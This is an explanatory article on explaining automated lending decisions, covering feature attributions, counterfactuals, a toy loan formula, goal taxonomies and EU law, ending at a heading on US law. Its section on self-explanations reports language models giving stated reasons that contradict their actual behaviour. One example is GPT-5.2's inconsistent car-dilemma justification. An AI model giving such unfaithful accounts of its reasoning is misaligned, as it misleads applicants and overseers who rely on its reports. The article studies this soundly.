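# Transparency, trustworthiness, understandability and completeness as separate goals of explaining automated decisions

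## What an explanation of an automated decision is, and six things it may be for

An automated decision is a decision that software makes about a particular case, such as when a lender's program turns down an application or a hospital's program flags a patient for review. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain such decisions to people. Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, date the term "explainable" to the mid-1970s and attribute the recent surge of interest in the field to machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from past examples instead of following rules written by people.

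Many British financial firms use AI that they only partly understand. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two of Britain's financial regulators, surveyed 118 firms in 2024. Three quarters already used AI, and nearly half of those had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Tom Mutton of the Bank told a UK Parliament committee that only 34% of managements felt they fully understood the models they used. These figures are getting old, and the regulators scheduled a new survey for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

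### The decision system, and why some are hard to inspect

A model turns facts about an applicant into a number, such as a probability of default, but someone still has to decide which numbers lead to approval. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) accordingly defines the AI system as one or several models together with any processing before and after them. The term "decision system" is equally broad and covers the model and its rules and thresholds, which together produce the automated decision.

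Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system of this sort from a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loan applications. Five models each estimate the chance of default, a small neural network merges the estimates into one probability, and a cut-off of 0.362 determines which applicants the system marks as likely defaulters. They chose this cut-off over the more obvious 0.5 because only about 22% of the borrowers in the data had defaulted. Lowering it to 0.30 would cause some applicants to lose their loans without any change to the model. Pratama and Tseng also report that the choice of cut-off affects the cost of lending mistakes more than the choice of model does. An explanation that covers only the model can therefore leave out a good part of the decision.

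Secrecy and complexity are different problems that both make a decision system hard to inspect. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "black box" both for a system whose workings the observer cannot access and for one whose workings the observer can access but not understand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list trade secrets, other people's privacy, and the fear that applicants will game the system as reasons for secrecy. Complexity can make a system hard to inspect even when its owner hides nothing. A neural network passes its input through many layers of multiplication by learned numbers, called weights, and one prediction can take millions of multiplications. Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* points out in its chapter *Methods Overview*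 that nobody can follow that calculation from start to finish.

Publishing everything about a system removes secrecy but doesn't make the system less complex. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, consider the extreme case, in which the owner prints out every weight in a network and every intermediate value. Nobody can use such a printout for any but the most trivial problems.

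Some models are small enough to avoid this problem. A person can read a short decision tree, or a formula with a handful of terms, and check any decision by hand. This stops working as the model grows. A reader can still look up a single term in a formula with hundreds of them, but can no longer keep the whole formula in mind. *Methods Overview* would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the simplest cases.

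### The thing explained, the method and the explanation

Suppose a lender runs a piece of analysis software on a refused application and posts the printout to the applicant. The refusal is the thing explained. The software carries out the explanation method. The printout is the explanation, meaning the information a person receives about a decision or a decision system. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, drew this division because the field had no settled usage. Among the definitions they collected, an explanation is an approximation of a complex model, an assignment of causal responsibility, or a measure of how well a human observer understands the reasons for a decision. (They themselves call the process the "explanation" and use a Latin word, *explanans*, for its output. The everyday sense, in which the explanation is the output, is the one kept here.)

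The division is useful when an explanation looks odd. If a printout gives the first letter of the applicant's surname as the main reason for refusal, the model may really use surnames, which would be a serious flaw, or the model may be sound and the method may have misrepresented it. The printout alone cannot show which. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations, sets out the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed method. A reader who goes by how plausible the explanation looks reaches the right conclusion in only one of the four.

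People also confuse explaining a model's prediction with explaining the real-world outcome the model is meant to predict. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) separates the two. A lender could explain very well how household finances lead people in an applicant's position to default, without telling her why the system predicted that she would default and turned her down.

An explanation can concern one decision or the behaviour of the whole system. The literature usually calls these explanations "local" and "global"; Sheh and Monteath call them justification and teaching. Flaws in a local explanation are much easier to miss. Sheh and Monteath observe that infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, much as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, and only one of them matches the process the system followed. An explanation that fits one applicant's refusal perfectly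 may therefore be useless for the next applicant.

### Four kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each input to a model, called a feature, a number for its contribution to the output. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a refused loan: a credit score of 580 contributes −0.35, an income of $28,000 contributes −0.25, existing debt of $10,000 contributes −0.15, and length of employment contributes +0.10. The proposed message to the applicant repeats that the credit score "contributed -0.35 to the decision", which may leave the applicant unsure what the 0.35 measures.

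The answer depends on the method. The numbers in that example come from SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. SHAP reveals the inputs to the model one at a time, in many different orders, using typical values for those not yet revealed. For each input, it averages the change in the model's output when that input is revealed. These averages add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and a baseline output, so if those four inputs were the only ones, they would put the applicant 0.65 below the baseline. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the attribution.

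SHAP and LIME are both widely used in finance, but they do not always agree. Pratama and Tseng found that the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features on a loan system. However, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43, which chance could easily produce with so few features (p = 0.18). An applicant who wants to know the main reason for a decision could therefore get a different answer depending on which method the lender uses.

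*Counterfactual explanation.* This kind states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, the lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Write *f* for the decision system, *x* for the applicant's facts, and *d* for some measure of the distance between two sets of facts. The ideal counterfactual is then the set of facts *x′* that

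minimises *d*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The choice of *d* matters a lot, and there is no mathematical way to decide whether another £15,000 a year is a bigger change than three more years at the same address. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what they are able to change. These are meant to help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. None of these purposes, they argue, requires the lender to reveal the system's internal logic. A counterfactual can therefore be true and useful even if the system stays entirely secret.

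A *surrogate* is a simpler model or rule that imitates the decision system and stands in for it, such as a short decision tree that gives the same answers as a neural network most of the time. Many researchers call the surrogate itself an explanation. Mittelstadt finds this confusing and treats the surrogate as a tool for deriving statements about the original. The worry is the cases where the two disagree. Sheh and Monteath note that, in general, the only way to find these cases is to probe for them. The kinds also overlap, since LIME's linear formula is a surrogate that is valid only near one applicant, and people read its coefficients as an attribution.

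A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, can decide a case and then write its own account of why it gave that answer. This *self-explanation* is the easiest kind of explanation to get, since it takes only one more question. It is also the kind researchers disagree about most.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares what three small open models wrote with SHAP attributions for their estimates of whether borrowers would repay real loans. Gemma-2-9B's written answer was that a higher ratio of debt to income counts against repayment, but according to the attributions, high ratios pushed its estimates towards repayment. The comparison is imperfect because the question about the ratio was general and did not refer to a particular loan, so the answer may have been textbook finance rather than a description of how the model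 made its estimates. That possibility is itself a problem for anyone planning to send such answers to applicants.

Sometimes a stated reason is plainly false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among quiz options with short profiles, and to say what was missing from an option they had ruled out. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the fact that the model called missing was in the profile.

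The case for self-explanations is stronger than these results suggest. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other models tried to predict how each one would answer a slightly altered case, with and without seeing its explanation of its original answer. The self-explanations closed 11–37% of the gap between unaided and perfect prediction. They also helped more than explanations by outside models, even stronger ones. But 5–15% of them misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, yet it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

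Self-explanations improve with model size, at least among smaller models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own verdict on it, then checked whether the verdict did reverse. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate. But they treat the edits as evidence about behaviour and warn against reading them as direct access to a model's reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, partly because the same model can give a different answer and a different explanation each time it is asked the same question. That objection matters less for an average over thousands of cases than for the single self-explanation that a refused applicant receives.

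A language model's account of another system's decision looks like a self-explanation, but it is a different kind of text. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four main attributions from their loan system, with the direction of each, and asked for two or three plain sentences. In the case they audited, the text reversed the direction of three of the four. The language model had not made the lending decision, so its text was a bad translation of the attributions rather than a self-explanation.

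### A small lending system, and Mara's refusal

Real systems are too large to check by hand, so an invented one will serve as the running example. It uses three yes/no facts about an applicant, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: the applicant has a high income
- B: the applicant has missed no payment in the last year
- C: the applicant has spent five years at one address

The model is a formula:

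Score = 20 + 30A + 20B + 10C + 20AB

The last term adds 20 points only when A and B are both 1. The lender approves any application that scores 70 or more. Both the formula and this threshold are part of the decision system. Three yes/no facts make eight possible kinds of applicant, and the table lists every decision the system can produce.

| Profile (ABC) | High income | No missed payment | Five years at one address | Score | Decision |
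|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | 20 | refuse |
| 001 | no | no | yes | 30 | refuse |
| 010 | no | yes | no | 40 | refuse |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | 50 | refuse |
| 100 | yes | no | no | 50 | refuse |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | 60 | refuse |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | 90 | approve |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | 100 | approve |

Mara is an applicant with profile 101. She earns well and has lived at one address for five years, but she missed a payment in the last year. She scores 60, and the lender refuses her. A counterfactual explanation would be that she would have got the loan if she had not missed the payment.

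When Mara asks for an explanation, she could be after any of several things, and so could the people who answer her. Six goals give six questions about the same refusal:

- Transparency: has the lender disclosed the formula and the threshold of 70, so that Mara or someone acting for her can inspect them?
- Completeness: how much of what produced her score of 60 and the refusal does the explanation cover?
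- Understandability: can Mara use the explanation to do something, such as predict the decision if she applies again after a year without a missed payment?
- Satisfaction: does Mara feel, or say, that she has had a good explanation?
- Trustworthiness: does this system deserve to have anyone rely on its verdict about Mara?
- Safety with reliability: does the system work consistently as intended on applications like Mara's, and does the lender keep the harm from wrong decisions acceptably low?

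Ordinary words don't clearly separate these questions. The dictionaries that Clinciu and Hastie consulted define "transparent" as clear and easy to understand, which merges disclosure with understanding. Mittelstadt uses "transparency" only for information about how people designed, tested and govern a system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines an explainable system as one that gives details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience, so a system could be explainable to an auditor but not to Mara. Her lender has put this sentence on its website: "Our lending system is explainable, so customers can trust it."

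## Breaking an explainability claim into separate goals

The sentence on the lender's website contains two words that could each mean several things, "explainable" and "trust", and a "so" that joins them. To find out what the lender has committed itself to, take each word in turn and ask:

1. What is it a property of? It could be the decision system, the explanation method, the explanation, the person who reads the explanation, or the institution that runs the system.
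2. What do people want it for?
3. What must hold first?

Trust is a property of a person, so the lender can't show that Mara has it by measuring its formula. The lender wants trust because customers who trust a lender come back. Trust has no particular precondition, since people often trust systems that nobody has explained to them. But if the lender means deserved trust, the system has to deserve it, and a survey of customers can't show whether it does.

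These questions are simplified from a scheme in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026). Researchers had been listing the goals of explanation for decades before that, and most of the vocabulary comes from their lists.

### Seven aims for a recommendation

A recommender system is a program that suggests films, products or news to its users, often with a short reason attached. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, name seven aims that such a reason can have. The glosses here follow Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*:

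- Transparency: explain how the system works
- Scrutability: let users tell the system it is wrong
- Trust: increase users' confidence in the system
- Effectiveness: help users make good decisions
- Efficiency: help users decide faster
- Persuasiveness: convince users to try or buy
- Satisfaction: make the system easier or more enjoyable to use

Tintarev and Masthoff warn that these aims can be incompatible. Anyone who evaluates an explanation therefore has to state which aim they are testing and choose a metric that suits it.

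Persuasiveness and effectiveness, for example, are easy to confuse, because in both cases the user may accept the suggestion. Gedikli and colleagues separated them in an experiment that Jannach and colleagues describe. Each of 105 participants saw one of ten types of explanation for some recommended films, with no other details, and rated how likely they were to want to watch each film. They then rated the same films with full details and a trailer, without knowing they were the same. If the two ratings were close, the explanation was effective. If the rating based on the explanation alone was higher, the explanation had oversold the film, which counted as persuasion. The experimenters measured efficiency by timing the participants, and satisfaction and transparency with a questionnaire. The questionnaire is a doubtful measure of transparency, since it records how transparent people find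 an explanation rather than how much anyone has disclosed.

Few researchers have been this careful. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, Nunes and Jannach (2017) reviewed 217 studies from a search they ran in 2016, and most did not explicitly state what their explanations were for. Of the 190 studies that proposed a technique or a tool, Nunes and Jannach found 21 without a sentence that even hinted at a purpose, and only 40 that included any evaluation beyond a toy example. In some studies of transparency, the researchers hoped for trust as a side effect. Nunes and Jannach counted one study about safety under effectiveness because they had no category for safety.

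The seven aims fit lending poorly in some respects. They suit users who are choosing something, but Mara has no choice to make. The list also omits whether an explanation is true and how much it covers. The lender could also achieve "trust", in the sense of greater confidence, even if its system doesn't deserve that confidence.

### Nine goals and their audiences

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* covers decision systems in general, and pairs each of nine goals with the people most likely to have it:

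| Goal | Rough meaning | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | confidence that the model will act as intended | domain experts, people affected |
| Causality | finding relationships that might turn out to be causal | domain experts, managers, regulators |
| Transferability | knowing where else the model can be used | domain experts, data scientists |
| Informativeness | getting information that supports a decision | everyone |
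| Confidence | robustness and stability of the model | domain experts, developers, managers, regulators |
| Fairness | seeing relationships that may reveal bias | people affected, regulators |
| Accessibility | letting non-experts help to improve the model | product owners, managers, people affected |
| Interactivity | letting users adjust and interact with the model | domain experts, people affected |
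| Privacy awareness | assessing what private data the model may expose | people affected, regulators |

In this table, "trustworthiness" means a kind of confidence, which only a person can have, while "confidence" means the stability of a model. Someone who took the two words in their ordinary senses would mistakenly look for evidence of trustworthiness in the model and evidence of confidence in people.

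The same review warns against calling a model explainable because it induces trust, and adds that a trustworthy model need not be explainable. It also holds that any explainable model should be trustworthy. Mara's lender might quote that in its defence, but the defence would be weak, because a lender can explain every term of a formula that is very bad at predicting who will repay.

### From the explanation method to a satisfied interest

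*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) proposes a chain of steps by which an explanation is supposed to achieve the goals of different people. An explanation method produces information, which a person works through to understand the system better. That understanding then affects how far the person's interests are satisfied. The person's background knowledge and circumstances such as time pressure can strengthen or weaken the links.

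The chain helps identify why an explanation failed. Suppose Mara receives a printout of feature attributions and is no better off. The numbers may be false, or they may be right but she can't read them. She may also understand them but have wanted to know whether the refusal was fair. A clearer layout would help only if she can't read the numbers.

Langer and colleagues hold that understanding is crucial to satisfying interests in general. This seems too strong if satisfaction only means feeling pleased. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) cites an experiment in which users given controls over a system reported higher satisfaction, even though the controls had random effects.

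Langer and colleagues divide every interest into an epistemic side and a substantial side. For fairness, the epistemic side is met when people can tell whether the system is fair, and the substantial side is met when the system is fair. Explanations can help with the epistemic side of any interest but often do little for the substantial side, because someone still has to change the system. When a person wants to keep control of her own decisions, the two sides tend to improve together. With trust, they can move in opposite directions, because a person who understands a system better can better judge whether to trust it and may therefore trust it less.

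Langer and colleagues went through more than 100 publications and listed 29 interests that explanations are supposed to satisfy. Most of the publications only asserted that explanations serve these interests. Thirteen linked explanations to trustworthiness and seven to safety, but none of these tested the link.

### Three axes, and an overseer

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* objects to lists of this kind because they present very different goals as equals, even though some presuppose others. It instead sorts several dozen goals along three axes.

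The *target* is whatever must have the property. Fairness and safety belong to the AI system, faithfulness to the explanation method, and accessibility to the explanation. Trust and satisfaction belong to people, and accountability and legal compliance to institutions. Someone who redesigns the explanation screen to fix a biased system is working on the explanation when the target is the system.

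The *functional role* is what people want the property for: knowledge, action, protection from harm, human experience, or moral and legal justification. One property can have several roles. An engineer may want faithful explanations to learn how a model works, while a marketing department wants them in order to win trust.

The *mode of justification* is the kind of reason behind a requirement. Accuracy rests on measurement, and simplicity is a means to other goals. Fairness is an ethical commitment, while legal compliance determines which other requirements count and how much. Separating these kinds of reason stops people from trading off an ethical obligation against a technical score as though both were on the same scale.

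The next step is to draw a graph of the goals. An arrow from one goal to another means that the first has to be met before anyone can meaningfully pursue the second. These are practical prerequisites, which are looser than logical or causal laws.

The paper's main example is human oversight. An organisation wants a person to catch malicious inputs and correct the system's errors, and the paper reduces this to two final goals, responsibility and performance. To be responsible, the overseer must know enough about the decision and its context, have self-control, have the power to change the outcome, and have intentions that suit the role. The paper uses these conditions to derive six goals for explanations and their use: understandability, fit to the context, actionability, efficiency, effectiveness and controllability. These goals depend on methods that are accessible, work fast enough to use,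 and let the overseer monitor the system. The other final goal, performance, depends on security and safety, which depend on a robust system, which depends on a robust explanation method.

The paper then checks how ready each goal is for use by asking whether it has a clear concept, a formal definition, an algorithm and a measure. Faithfulness does well, since researchers can alter the inputs and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Actionability also has tests, based on interventions that researchers define in advance. But understandability, effectiveness and fit to the context still lack precise definitions. These three of the six goals are among those that concern the overseer most directly. The goals are also technically hard to combine, because most of the measurable ones rely on feature attributions, whereas actionability is better suited to methods that explain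 a decision through concepts people recognise.

The outcome is a set of research tasks, such as building methods that preserve the order of causes and running psychological studies of what makes an explanation effective. A lender may find the conditions that an overseer must meet more useful. If a loan officer reviews the refusal of Mara's loan application but has no power to reverse it, a better explanation will not make the officer responsible for the decision.

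One of the arrows is hard to accept because a system can be robust without any explanation method. The paper notes that engineers already build security and safety into systems without one. The arrow makes more sense if it concerns the overseer's ability to *tell* that the system is robust, which is the epistemic side in Langer and colleagues' terms. The paper is also inconsistent about the order of the layers, so two teams could follow it and draw opposite graphs. It generally advises that goals for explanations presuppose goals for the system, which in turn rest on human and institutional goals. But its oversight example puts explanations at the bottom, the system above them and people at the top. A second example, about legal audits, also starts from explanations and puts institutions at the top.

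This is a particular case of the general objection that such schemes rest on expert judgement, which *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* concedes. Computer scientists and philosophers assigned the labels and discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus, which doesn't show how often a different group would choose the same labels. The paper accepts that other valid decompositions may exist and that its own lacks large-scale empirical validation. It argues that the structure is still useful because it makes assumed dependencies explicit, so others can dispute them, and it proposes expert surveys and labelling studies to test them.

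The reply is adequate for separating a claim into its goals, because readers can see that "trust" and "safety" have different targets without settling on a single correct graph. It does not justify using a graph as proof that one goal must come before another.

### Where the definitions disagree

People use these terms differently, although all of the above assumes they don't. Transparency is probably the worst case. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* calls a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, so transparency depends partly on what a human can grasp. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, define transparency as disclosing the relevant elements of a system to its users, and explainability as clarifying the system's output by showing how those elements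 are connected. Designers can build both into the system. The paper uses "interpretability" and "understandability" for what the user then knows.

Their example is a robot that helps a human search a collapsed house. If the robot reports only that it is going to search the kitchen, it has disclosed a decision, but its teammate can only guess the reason. If it adds that its sensors have detected two trapped people there, it has also clarified the decision.

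Suppose one lender uses Mara's short formula and keeps it secret, while another publishes every weight of an enormous neural network. Under the definition in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, only the secret formula is transparent, but if transparency means disclosure, only the published network is. (Verhagen and colleagues might hesitate to call the network transparent, because they also want disclosure to enable users to analyse the information, which depends partly on the users' abilities.) Disclosure is the better meaning for anyone who has to check a claim, because an outsider can establish that a document is public without testing anybody's comprehension, and the other meaning can be called "understandability".

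Other words have similar problems:

- *Explainability.* Rosenfeld and Richardson define it as the user's ability to understand an algorithm. Verhagen and colleagues reply that this describes understandability.
- *Trust.* For Jannach and colleagues the aim is to increase it. For Langer and colleagues the aim is to calibrate it, so an explanation that makes people rightly suspicious of a bad system is a success.
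- *Completeness.* The vocabulary in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* treats this as another name for sufficiency, meaning enough information to act on. Mara's counterfactual might then be complete, even though it mentions only her missed payment and leaves out most of what produced her score.
- *Justification.* Tintarev (2023) notes that people sometimes use this word for an explanation that is useful but not fully transparent. Sheh and Monteath use it for any explanation of a single decision.

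Langer and colleagues called for common definitions in 2021. Five years later, the vocabulary in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* still describes the goal of transparency as "Have transparent systems", the same phrase that appears in Langer and colleagues' table. Anyone who makes a claim about explainability would do better to define each term than to wait for agreement.

### The claims inside the lender's sentence

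"Our lending system is explainable, so customers can trust it" could commit the lender to any or all of these claims:

| Possible claim | Property of | What people want it for | What must hold first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender has disclosed the formula and the threshold | the decision system, as far as the lender discloses it | inspection by Mara or her adviser | nothing else in this table |
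| The explanation is true of the system | the explanation and the method behind it | not acting on a false reason | someone can compare the explanation with the system |
| The explanation covers what produced the score and the refusal | the explanation | not missing a reason that mattered | the lender has defined what the explanation should cover |
| Applicants can use the explanation to predict a later decision | the explanation and the reader together | planning the next application | the explanation is true for the cases they will meet |
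| Applicants feel the explanation is good | the reader | a better experience, fewer complaints | nothing else in this table |
| Applicants are willing to rely on the system | the reader | repeat business | nothing else in this table |
| The system deserves that reliance | the decision system | decisions worth relying on | the system is reliable and safe enough for this use |
| The system works consistently as intended, and harm from wrong decisions stays acceptably low | the decision system and the institution that corrects its mistakes | protection of applicants | someone has defined the intended performance and the acceptable harm |

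Applicants could be pleased with their explanations and willing to rely on the system even if every other claim in the table were false. A lender looking for an easy way to call its system "explainable" will be tempted to collect evidence about applicants' satisfaction and willingness to rely on it.

The "so" adds another claim, which can be read in two ways. It may mean that explanations cause customers to trust the system. The lender could test this, and might find that it is false. Mara would learn from the formula that her missed payment took 40 points off her score, more than her high income added. She might well trust the system less after that, even though there was nothing wrong with the explanation. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* likewise says that transparency about recommendations need not increase trust if the explanation is hard to understand or exposes undesirable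 behaviour.

The "so" may instead mean that being explainable is a reason to think the system deserves trust, but that doesn't follow either. A full account of how the formula reached 60 doesn't show whether people with Mara's profile repay their loans. It could help an auditor with repayment records find out, but the evidence would then come from the records and the audit.

"Customers" is also vague. People who got loans have little reason to ask for an explanation, and Mara, whom the lender turned down, may not count as a customer.

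## Deciding which goals apply: the people involved and the law

The lender doesn't have to back up every claim in that table. Which ones it needs depends on who will use the explanation, and what for. At least four people could use an explanation of Mara's refusal:

| Person | What they would use it for | Goal that matters most | Goal they can drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | contesting the refusal, or getting a loan next time | understandability | transparency |
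| A loan officer | deciding whether to overrule the system | trustworthiness | completeness |
| A developer | finding faults in the system | completeness | satisfaction |
| An auditor | checking that the system is lawful and fair | transparency | satisfaction |

Publishing the formula would not help Mara much in working out what to do next. She needs more information to contest this decision than to change the next one. If her bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, she has to know that the lender used it. If she suspects that the formula treats some group unfairly, she needs an auditor, because a letter about a single refusal cannot show whether it does.

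The loan officer wants to know whether the system tends to get cases like Mara's wrong. The most useful fact would be how often people with a similar profile repay. A breakdown of every score would mostly slow the officer down.

A developer needs completeness because the fault may be in the part an explanation leaves out. Suppose someone typed 20 instead of 2 in the last term of the formula. All eight decisions would stay the same, so no counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake. If the lender later raised the threshold to 75, it would approve applicants with profile 110, whom it would refuse under the correct formula.

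An auditor needs access to the system to compare the lender's account with what the system does. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, report an argument by Busuioc, Curtin and Almada that an explanation presents only selected details, so proper scrutiny requires disclosure of the model itself. An auditor with access to many cases can also check whether explanations are equally faithful for different groups of people, which a single applicant could not do. Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, cite a study which found that explanations can be more faithful for some groups than for others.

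All four need faithful explanations. A false reason would lead Mara to fix the wrong thing and the developer to look for a fault in the wrong place.

### What people in these roles want

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, use much the same four groups, which they call subjects, operators, developers and validators. They recommend counterfactual explanations for subjects, operators and validators, and feature attributions for developers and validators. These recommendations are based on the literature and judgement, not on a test. The paper also lists building trust in decisions as a goal of subjects such as patients and customers. This goal is more plausible for a patient choosing a treatment than for Mara.

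Interviews provide more direct evidence. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, talked to 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews averaged 23 minutes. Only about half of the professionals said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got, although the researchers had expected all of them to want more and better explanations. Four said that they, or others in their role, did not need to go into the technical details.

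Many of them wanted to explore the system and have someone to ask about it. One, who had to pass a system's answers on to a commander, would change one input at a time to see what changed, and would not use a tool that they still did not understand. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. This suggests giving a loan officer a screen where they can change Mara's details and see the new decision, plus a list of the system's known weaknesses. Thirteen of the 18 also raised the needs of other people. A loan officer also has someone else's needs to consider, because Mara may ask why the system refused her.

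Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues argue that an explanation for a loan applicant must be fundamentally different from one for a data scientist debugging the same model. The interviews partly contradict this, since people in different roles sometimes wanted the same things explained in the same way. Nearly all of the 18 interviewees had also worked in more than one role. Choosing goals by what someone is about to do is therefore safer than choosing them by job title.

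However, all the interviewees had postgraduate degrees, and many had worked with military or intelligence systems. None spoke as someone a system had turned down. The interviews can help in choosing goals for the officer, the developer and the auditor, but they contain almost nothing about what an applicant like Mara wants. For applicants, the law already settles some of these choices.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

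The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 restricts decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the decision's significance and likely consequences. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and how much information would satisfy it.

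The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave an answer on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information, and another asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

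The CJEU's answer combines several goals. According to the judgment, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". "Actually applied" means that the explanation must be faithful to the system used, so a plausible account of how such systems usually work is not enough. "Concise" and "intelligible" mean that it must be understandable. The person must also be able to tell which of her personal data the system used, which is a modest completeness requirement. The CJEU's German press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025), states that the explanation must enable her to understand the decision and contest it, which is the purpose in the first row of the table above.

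A lender could publish its whole algorithm and still break this rule, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This supports counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed partly with the GDPR in mind. But Mara's counterfactual mentions only her missed payment, so it would probably not satisfy the rule by itself.

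A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. The system may therefore be transparent to a judge but not to the person it assessed.

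### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so we will assume from here on that Mara's lender used machine learning to produce its formula.

Article 13 concerns the people who use a system in their work. The provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the "deployer", in this case the lender, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 13 uses the term transparency, but it mainly requires understandability and information about reliability. This suits the loan officer quite well, but it gives Mara nothing directly.

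The current text of Article 86, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people in Mara's position a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision". The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR can miss. But it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

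Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the technical requirements for those systems and the duties of the companies involved. For lending, these rules, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

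Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the new law did not postpone. It therefore formally applies in December 2026, as Austria's consumer ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), had told consumers to expect before the change. It is much less clear whether anyone can use it yet, because the Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2). Under that article, if a high-risk system was in service before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. A system that refuses a loan in December 2026 is already in service before the postponed date of December 2027, so on a literal reading Article 86 cannot apply to any lending decision for another year. One argument against that reading is that the Omnibus describes the exemption as relief from new requirements and certification, and does not mention the rights of people like Mara. A cautious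 lender would answer her request anyway.

She may not need Article 86. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. In the text that Lawplayer reproduces, the consumer can obtain a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including its "logic and risks", as part of a right to human intervention. A directive works through national laws, so the details depend on the country, but Article 86 seems to add little for ordinary consumer loans.

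### Specific reasons under US law

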